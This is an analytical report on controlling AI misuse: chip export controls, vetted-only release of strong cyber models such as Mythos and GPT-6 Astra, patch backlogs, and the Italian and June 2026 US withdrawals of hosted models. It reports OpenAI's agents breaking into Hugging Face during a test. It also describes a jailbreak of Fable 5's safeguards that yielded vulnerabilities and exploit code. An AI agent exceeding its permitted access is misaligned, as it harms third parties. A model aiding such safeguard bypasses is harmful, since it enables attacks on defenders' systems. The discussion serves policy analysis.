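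The controls are only one reason for the difference in computing power between American and Chinese companies. Goldman Sachs projected that large American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for the major Chinese ones. Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy the chips they wanted. But according to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would probably have less computing power even without the controls.

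### How long a control delays a capability

Better chips and training methods make AI cheaper for everyone, but not everyone gains equally. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that a given ability gets cheaper, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that the same amount of computing power produces a better system, so those with the most computing power can reach abilities that nobody had before.

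If training becomes ten times as efficient, a laboratory with 100 chips can do what used to take 1,000, and one with 100,000 can do what used to take a million. The small laboratory may reach the level the large one had a few years earlier, but the large one will have advanced too. Chip controls can therefore keep a rival behind the frontier, even though they cannot keep any particular ability scarce for long. The lead matters less for uses where extra ability adds little, such as voice-cloning fraud once the cloned voices already fool most people.

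A simple formula gives the delay for a fixed ability. Suppose a control multiplies the cost of the ability by k, and progress divides that cost by f each year. After t years, the cost is k/f^t times what it was before the control. A buyer with a fixed budget can afford the ability again when f^t = k, which gives:

Delay in years = ln k / ln f

If k is 3 and f is 6, the delay is 0.61 years, or about 7 months. If f is 3, it is exactly one year. The table gives the delay in months for other values.

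| Increase in cost (k) | Cost falls 3-fold a year | Cost falls 6-fold a year | Cost falls 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 7.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 3-fold | 12 | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| 10-fold | 25 | 15 | 12 |

Raising the cost further has diminishing returns, because the delay depends on the logarithm of k. A ninefold increase in cost delays the buyer only twice as long as a threefold one. Grey-market prices suggest k is at most about 2 for someone who needs only a few chips. For a company that needs a huge cluster, k could be much higher, since the chips may not be for sale in that quantity.

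Estimates of f vary a lot, partly because they measure different things. Bernardi and colleagues describe the cost of training a model like GPT-3 falling to a tenth in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, notes that OpenAI's price for output of roughly GPT-4 quality fell about 15-fold between early 2023 and the release of GPT-4.1 around two years later, or nearly 4-fold a year. Puri also found that the model size needed to reach a given test score had fallen about tenfold in one year, though this figure may overstate real progress because developers sometimes tune models to do well on tests. Across this range, a threefold increase in cost would delay someone by six months to a year.

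The formula also assumes that the buyer's budget stays the same. If the buyer's computing power grows, the two rates multiply and the delay shrinks. With an f of 6, the 16-fold American advantage gives a delay of about 19 months. The Institute for Progress expected China's computing power to grow about 1.9-fold in a year, which would shorten the delay to about 14 months. This is close to the institute's own figure of 13 months, but f is so uncertain that the match could easily be a coincidence.

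### Rival states, armies and small offenders

Supporters of chip controls have different aims. One is to keep China behind in advanced AI, and CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that this is the controls' real purpose. Defenders could use the delay to repair software before Chinese developers have a model that can find its flaws. 80,000 Hours expects Chinese models to match the most powerful American ones about six months later, so defenders currently have little time to adapt.

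Another aim is to limit military use and surveillance. Some institutions with links to China's defence industry want very few chips. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, lists a state-owned institute that awarded a contract for four A100s. Shanghai Maritime University sought two other data-centre chips and ten gaming cards for the remote control of a container terminal. When smugglers can move hundreds of thousands of chips, BIS is unlikely to stop purchases this small. Controls are more likely to limit uses that need a lot of computing power, such as analysing video from a whole country's cameras. However, a government can give its police priority when chips are scarce, so the shortage may fall mainly on ordinary companies.

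Export controls are least suited to stopping fraudsters and other small offenders. Puri broke past cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes into the text, images and audio that an offender would have to generate. He measured how much computing power each piece needed on a V100, an older Nvidia chip that export controls do not cover, and varied the assumptions in repeated simulations. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, were enough for every campaign he studied. By BIS's measure, ten V100s have little more computing power than one H100.

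Puri assumes that offenders would use models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and he acknowledges that nobody has fully proved such models can carry out these campaigns. The simulation also covers only generating content, while a fraudster still needs victims and a way to collect the money. These gaps weaken the claim that small models make such crimes easy, but they do not make chip controls more useful against those crimes.

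Lowering the limit would not solve the problem. Puri measured several ordinary workloads, including protein structure prediction and training spam filters, and all of them needed more computing power than the harmful campaigns. A limit low enough to stop those campaigns would therefore also block the ordinary work, giving it a very poor Targetedness Ratio in Anderljung and Hazell's terms. However, Puri accepts that limits on computing power can help against threats that grow with scale, such as drone swarms and mass surveillance.

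These studies measure chips, computing power and test scores. None estimates whether the controls changed the number of people a government persecuted or the number of attacks offenders carried out. A researcher could perhaps compare Chinese police forces that had bought chips before October 2022 with similar forces that had not, but smuggling would make the comparison less reliable, and the police would be unlikely to share their records. The controls seem to have had a substantial effect on the supply of computing power, but their effect on downstream harm is unknown.

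The controls' financial costs are easier to see. Companies have invested more than $30 billion in data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries, much of it to serve Chinese customers whom they may now have to drop. A day after the November rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of the Dubai company Damac gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal without explaining why. People in the industry expect some operators to cut prices to attract new customers, who will probably be American.

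## Releasing the strongest cyber models only to vetted users

Chip controls do little to stop small offenders, but a developer that offers hosted access can decide who may send requests to a finished model. Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have done this with the models that are best at breaking into computers, giving the full capabilities to people who defend computer systems and trying to keep them from everyone else. If this works, it would deny offenders the capabilities while avoiding the outcome in the last row of the invented table, where a restriction weakened defenders and total harm went up.

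### Project Glasswing and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company was worried about the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) and writing exploits (programs that use those flaws). Anthropic claims in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year.

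Project Glasswing gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it for defensive work, such as scanning their own code and testing their own systems. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, the price was $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

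Anthropic then widened access in steps:

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 launch partners and over 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, based in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public, to a version named Fable 5 that blocks risky cyber work |
| 21 August | Large business customers, through a product that scans their code with Mythos 5 |
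| 6 October | Security professionals who pass vetting, in three tiers |

The public waited only nine weeks for a model of this class, although the version it received had safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed its new safeguards made the release safe enough. Outsiders would need to test those safeguards to know whether Anthropic was right.

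Later versions of Fable and Mythos also share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The restriction is now mainly the filter between the public and the model, so an offender has to get past either the filter or the vetting. By default, Mythos users must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to look for misuse.

In August, Anthropic shared the model's results but not the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind, because a user can try to steer the model towards an attack. Customers of the scanning product get a list of flaws in their own code, with suggested repairs, but cannot ask for an exploit. Limiting scans to code the customer owns seems to separate defenders from attackers better than judging each request, since most attackers do not own the code they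 want to break into. The product would not help defenders who need to test a system by attacking it.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. On 1 September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach "Critical", the top level for cyber capability in its safety framework. Two days later it began giving the model to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In June, Axios had reported that OpenAI was giving unrestricted access to its cyber models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. OpenAI said in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it planned to widen access and relax the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

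### Toner's adaptation buffer

Neither company expects these abilities to stay scarce for long. Their approach fits an argument that Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made before Mythos Preview existed. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a biological weapon, that some people would try, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them, but she does not think the solution is to keep dangerous models from these people indefinitely.

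Toner's argument depends on whether a policy targets the frontier, meaning whatever system is the most capable at the time, or a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, so a government can watch the frontier by watching a few very large computing clusters. But the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, as it did for GPT-3. Toner writes that a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip within a couple of years.

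A novice needs only a model that is good enough for the misuse, not the best one. Because a model with that level of capability gets easier to build over time, a rule that keeps it from everyone must cover more people and more equipment each year. Toner compares this to a world in which a small nuclear weapon took less and less uranium to make. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

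Toner proposes treating the gap between the best models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. They could train the staff of power and water companies, build the newest models into widely used security software, and plan how to recover from a major attack. Most of these measures restrict no one, and many do not involve AI. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability a little, for which Toner accepts some targeted restrictions, or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner.

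Some people object that frontier models are what matter, because defenders can always use a newer model than attackers have. Toner thinks this will work to some extent and counts it as part of using the buffer. But a better model does not help a hospital that has nobody to install the fixes.

However, she is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive together. Someone may also discover a technique that makes already public models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without warning. Her argument is compatible with chip export controls that aim to limit how many developers can build the largest clusters. It does not cover the danger of AI systems escaping human control, to which she is less confident people can adapt.

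### Permanent control or resilience

Toner was replying partly to a paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They favour non-proliferation, as with nuclear weapons. In Toner's summary, governments would track advanced chips, developers would secure the weights of models that people could misuse, and safeguards would make the models less helpful to attackers. These measures target terrorists and other malicious actors, and the paper deals with competition between great powers separately.

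The case for non-proliferation rests on the size of the worst outcome. If one attack could kill millions of people, a government that lets a capability spread and relies on good defences is taking a huge risk. This argument is more persuasive for biological weapons than for hacking. A company can often restore its computers from a backup, and defenders learn something from each attack, but in a biological attack many people may die before a new vaccine arrives. However, the severity of the worst outcome does not make permanent control feasible, and the paper needs an answer to Toner's point about falling costs.

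Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, go further than Toner in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want governments to invest first in resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because the weapons depend on material that is hard to obtain, such as enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since the basic techniques are well known and rivals can match the best models within months. To keep a dangerous ability scarce, a government would have to license models, restrict open-weight releases and perhaps control what researchers publish. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat these controls, and the damage would be greater if nobody had built other defences.

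They support this with the history of computer security. The US government tried to restrict encryption software through export controls and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It eventually gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Tools that find flaws automatically have outperformed unaided humans for years and are free to download. Defenders have benefited more from these tools than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

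The comparison with those tools is weaker than it looks because many of them find inputs that crash a program, but a skilled person must still work out whether an attacker could use the crash. Mythos can do that part too. Axios reported that in one test it wrote an exploit for an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes. If a shortage of skilled attackers was protecting many systems, the new models remove more of that protection than the old tools did. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the earlier transition was rough, with 15-year-olds taking down major websites, and that government action might plausibly have reduced the harm.

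The three positions are closer on Glasswing than on AI policy generally. Kapoor and Narayanan call it important but insufficient, and accept that restricting access may help in the short run. Toner supports short delays. A supporter of non-proliferation would presumably want the same restriction to last longer. The three would disagree once an open-weight model reaches the level of Mythos Preview, because stopping its release would require the sort of government control that Kapoor and Narayanan oppose. Toner's approach will have worked if defenders have fixed the most dangerous flaws by then.

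### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. That timeline would give defenders a head start of about 8 to 14 months from the April launch.

Nearly all the figures on how vetted users have used the model come from Anthropic. Its *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, and a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual. The update does not report how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total.

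More information is available for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the company's May figures to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November on the same dashboard:

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
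| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

A patch is an update that repairs a flaw. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in 164 days, or about 23 a week. At that rate, patching the rest would take almost four years, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. If half of the reports did not need a patch, the work would still take almost two years, which is longer than the head start.

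Some of this backlog is less serious than it looks. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an independent check, so they may include false alarms. Maintainers have had little time to act on recent reports, and Anthropic may miss patches that they don't announce. They have probably also started with the worst flaws. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, so the average leaves out slow repairs if it counts only finished patches.

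Too few people are available to handle all the flaws that AI models find. By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of those to maintainers, citing limited capacity. Some of the rest were already known. Many maintainers are volunteers, and a few asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The unreported flaws are also a risk, because anyone who stole the list would have them without needing Mythos.

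Companies that repair their own code move faster. In its first three weeks, a scanning product running on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public, helped customers patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. These may have been less serious than the open-source flaws, but the comparison suggests that having staff to make repairs matters more than having the best model.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger of findings and found problems with the company's numbers. In September the ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while the dashboard listed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The ledger also had more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information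 about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check his counts. His statement that only 0.8% of findings had been fixed is less fair, because it counts every possible flaw that Claude had flagged, including thousands that no person had looked at. Maintainers had fixed about 9% of the findings that they had received and that Anthropic had not withdrawn.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. The ledger partly addresses this. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from a description of the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can check it against the hash to confirm that it hasn't changed. This makes it harder to invent findings afterwards, but it doesn't show that the flaws are serious.

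A count of patches is also a poor guide to how much safer a system is, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works. As an invented example, suppose a system has ten usable flaws, and an attacker with a strong model has a 30% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. If defenders fix five, it falls only to 83%. For an attacker with a 3% chance of finding each flaw, the same repairs cut the chance of success from 26% to 14%. Partial repairs may therefore reduce the risk from weak attackers by a much larger proportion than the risk from attackers with strong models, unless defenders fix nearly everything first.

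### When a patch gives the flaw away

A patch protects only those who install it. It can even help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what the developers fixed. The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack fell from about 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023, and is now often less than a day, according to Cisco figures cited in FedTech's *Government Can Coordinate a New Vulnerability Response Model* (2026). Meanwhile, the median time that companies took to patch critical flaws rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025, according to Verizon figures cited in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). Most of this deterioration came before Mythos Preview, so Glasswing did not cause it. But each additional patch now gives attackers several weeks in which many companies are exposed.

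Installing patches in a hurry can itself cause disruption. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft's email, American banks, airlines and an internal network at the US National Security Agency. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, relays a report that bank executives and agency officials blamed updates meant to protect their systems against AI-assisted hackers. An unnamed congressional official said that organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems could handle. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said he was 98% certain that the outages were not a cyberattack, and blamed new technology running on very old computers. These accounts are early and mostly second-hand, but if they are right, preparing for attacks has already caused some of the disruption that people feared from the attacks.

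### Could attackers find the same flaws without Mythos?

The restriction has little value if offenders can do as well with other models. Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Some critics make the stronger claim that even small open-weight models could find the same flaws.

There is good evidence that Mythos was never the only tool that could find serious flaws. eWeek's *'Patch Wave' Warning* reports that the security firm Theori used its own AI tool to find, in about an hour, a flaw that gives an intruder full control of every major version of Linux shipped since 2017. Details of how to exploit it became public while some versions still had no patch. VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, that the company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. By September, Garrity had counted 18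 flaws in the ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. If honest researchers keep finding the same flaws independently, criminals can presumably find some of them too.

The comparison with earlier Claude models favours Anthropic. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla later found 271, about 12 times as many, while testing Mythos Preview. But nobody held the amount of searching constant, and Mozilla's staff had learnt from the first attempt.

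An attacker who finds a flaw also has to write an exploit for it. Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, but maintains that they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at writing exploits. To test the claim about small models fairly, researchers would have to count false alarms and give the models a whole program to search, which is much harder than examining lines already known to be faulty. Mythos most likely gave its users a real but temporary advantage, larger for writing exploits than for finding flaws.

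That advantage is already spreading. With its safeguards off, the generally available Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% on one of Anthropic's own cyber tests, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Prices have also fallen, with Mythos 5.2 costing $8 per million input tokens in late November, less than a third of what the weaker Mythos Preview cost in April.

Vetting can also fail if someone steals a vetted user's account. Anthropic requires new partners to meet its security standards, but about 200 organisations were in Glasswing by June, which gave thieves many more employee accounts to target than in April.

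### Attacks since April

People have reported many AI-assisted attacks since the launch. In November, India's national computer emergency team warned that attackers were using AI to abuse trusted business procedures and trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) describes a letter from two senators, who also pointed to data breaches at Japanese companies and to flaws that AI had found in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Government websites in Europe and elsewhere had gone offline after researchers disclosed the PHP flaws. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, report that AI's boosters and its fiercest critics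 both expect such disruption to become a normal part of life.

These reports cannot show whether restricting Mythos reduced harm. They do not establish that the attackers used a restricted model, and nobody knows how many attacks there would have been if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The clearest example of a benefit is small. Anthropic says a partner bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account.

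Better evidence may be possible, because organisations joined Glasswing at different times. Researchers could compare successful attacks on software whose makers joined in April with attacks on similar software whose makers joined in June or not at all. They would have to check for displacement, since attackers who found one product harder to break into might move to another, which would make Glasswing look more effective than it was.

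Limits on outside users also cannot prevent harm from a developer's own systems. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

### Who gets protected first

All 11 launch partners are headquartered in the United States, and most are very large companies. Anthropic acknowledged in June that the first group had too few members from power, water, healthcare and communications, and added some. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also gained access. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program that countless devices use to transfer data, was not in the first group. According to the security company Liverton Security, he said the group left out many projects the internet depends on.

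Starting with the largest software makers is justified because if Microsoft repairs Windows, every hospital that runs Windows can get the repair without using Mythos. Anthropic chose its June partners partly on this basis, and estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. Starting with individual hospitals would probably have protected far fewer patients per hour of work.

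But a hospital gets that protection only when it installs the patch. A bank with a large security team may install it overnight, while a small hospital may take weeks. During those weeks, the hospital could be in more danger than if nobody had found the flaw, unless attackers were about to find it anyway. Kapoor and Narayanan name hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies as most at risk, and want public money for testing their systems. Attackers may also turn to these targets if they find banks harder to rob.

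Access has become easier since the summer. Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund pays for organisations that help secure open-source projects to use its models. Security professionals can apply for vetting from any paid account, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). These changes help organisations that have a security professional, but a small clinic or town council often has none. It would benefit more from a product that repairs its systems automatically or a shared team that does the work.

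The companies' choices now also affect competition among security firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage, as talent and data are, so a firm that fails the vetting may lose customers to one that passes.

Defenders outside the United States depend on the American government as well as the companies for access. Anthropic is expanding Glasswing in collaboration with US officials, and after a government directive interrupted access to Mythos 5 in June, the company first restored it to a set of US organisations. A country without any partners still benefits from patches to Windows and Linux, but its own health records or tax software may serve only a few million people, while for most of the June partners, an attack could affect 100 million.

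## Sudden withdrawals of hosted models: Italy in 2023 and the US directive of June 2026

A provider can switch off a hosted model for millions of people in a few hours. Gun and pesticide bans work more slowly because people still have what they bought earlier. Sudden withdrawals are therefore a promising way to learn what people do when they lose access to AI. Governments caused one in Italy in 2023 and a worldwide one in June 2026.

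### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. It objected to OpenAI collecting people's personal data to train the model, not to misuse of the chatbot, and lifted the ban in late April after the company responded to its concerns. Two economists used the ban to study programmers, because it took a popular model away from one country while neighbouring countries kept it.

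Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, took their data from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and which records what each of them does. They used the difference-in-differences method to compare Italy with other European countries. A year later they replaced this paper with a larger one, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, and the main result changed:

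| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 |
| Comparison countries | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain |
| Main measure of output | Releases of finished software | Several kinds of coding work combined |
| Change in Italy | Down about 50% for two working days, then back to normal | No significant change overall |

The 50% fall was a drop of 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%, in the chance that a programmer released software on a given day. The result is fragile because it applied only to programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and three other measures of their activity showed no significant change. The larger study is better evidence, and it suggests that most programmers coped with the withdrawal.

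It also found that less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their edits. More experienced users closed fewer reported problems, though this result weakens after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing down beginners who could not spot them. They cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. The chatbot may also just have been a distraction.

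If that explanation is right, a model can hinder people who don't know enough to check its output. A novice hacker in 2023 might have wasted time on faulty code in the same way, but current models make this much less likely.

Many Italians looked for a way around the ban, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Using a Google search index with a maximum of 100, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that Italian searches about VPNs were about 52 points higher on the first working day than trends in other EU countries would predict. Over the week they were about 21 points higher on average. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%.

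These figures are evidence of evasion, where people keep using the same product by another route. The study has no data on how many people switched to a different model. Switching would have been easy, since GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, still worked in Italy. Many companies forbid VPNs on their networks, so the ban may have been harder to evade for an office worker than for a fraudster with a private laptop.

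Neither version of the study counted frauds or any other harm. Researchers could still check whether phishing emails in Italian became rarer in April 2023 compared with those in French or Spanish. Any effect would probably be small, because evasion was so easy.

### From the release of Fable 5 to the end of the controls

The second withdrawal began with a letter from the US government. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of Project Glasswing partners.

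At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the company needed a licence to give either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

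Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department ended the controls on both models on 30 June. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* gives the same date. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July.

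Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter and four commitments: to let government testers examine important new models and their safeguards before release, to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to work towards a voluntary industry standard.

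Anthropic is also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for grading bypasses (jailbreaks). Its criteria would be how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily someone could learn the technique. The first criterion is close to marginal risk, which the two sides disagreed about in June.

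### What the bypass added

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason for the order. It cited national security powers, including one that applies when a product poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

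Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the bypass narrow and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all releases of advanced models. In the company's later tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a much weaker Claude model.

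If those tests are sound, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result. The post also omits how much help each model received, which matters because a flaw is easier to find when someone has pointed to the right code.

Officials also had reasons to be careful. Ten days before the directive, Anthropic itself had warned that existing safeguards were not ready for a general release. An official who had read that warning and then heard of a bypass three days after the release could reasonably worry that a worse one would follow. These reasons support a short pause to investigate more strongly than an open-ended order without a stated reason.

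However, nationality was a poor way to separate dangerous users from safe ones. If Anthropic had been able to enforce the order as written, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital lost access. The rule makes more sense against foreign intelligence services, but they could presumably use an American's account.

The new filter may not have made much difference either. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could do the same work, so an attacker still gets an answer unless the safeguards on Opus 4.8 stop the request.

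### Is hosted access an export?

With a hosted model, only the user's requests and the model's answers cross the border. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) notes that regulators and companies therefore struggle to say what counts as an export. US law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export", which is how the directive could apply to Anthropic's own offices.

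The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for the government, which is that export controls have always covered intangible software and technology, and that an advanced model has both civilian and military uses. This is a good argument for controlling the model's weights, but it less clearly justifies controlling conversations with the model.

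The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, calls the department's approach novel. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that using software in the cloud is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The bill on remote access, which Congress has not yet passed, suggests that its sponsors saw a gap in existing law for both hosted models and rented chips.

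The letter's wording is also a problem. Under the regulations, "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name that item. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is odd that the department cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries but restricted foreign nationals from every country. The essay adds that Anthropic might plausibly have relied on an exception for published software.

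The company obeyed instead, and one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology firm with developers in Canada, filed its complaint in Washington on 23 June, according to The Next Web (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that the firm argued no existing export category covers access to hosted models. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the court may never have to rule on that argument.

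Mondaq warns that, on a broad reading of the directive, any company that lets foreigners use an AI product online might need a licence, not just Anthropic. On a narrower reading, the government only wanted to control help with cyberattacks. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds, which would at least let developers know in advance which models it worries about.

### Did users move to Chinese models?

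In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the directive pushed the world towards Chinese open-weight models. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and promised "borderless access". A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on an Alibaba model, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the timing was not a coincidence.

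The timing shows very little about cause. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 am on 13 June, Beijing time, and Z.ai released its model that day. A day is too short to build a large model, so Z.ai could at most have brought the release forward or changed its advertising, and Rio had little more time. The advertising is still some evidence for their argument, because it suggests that sellers expected customers to worry about losing access.

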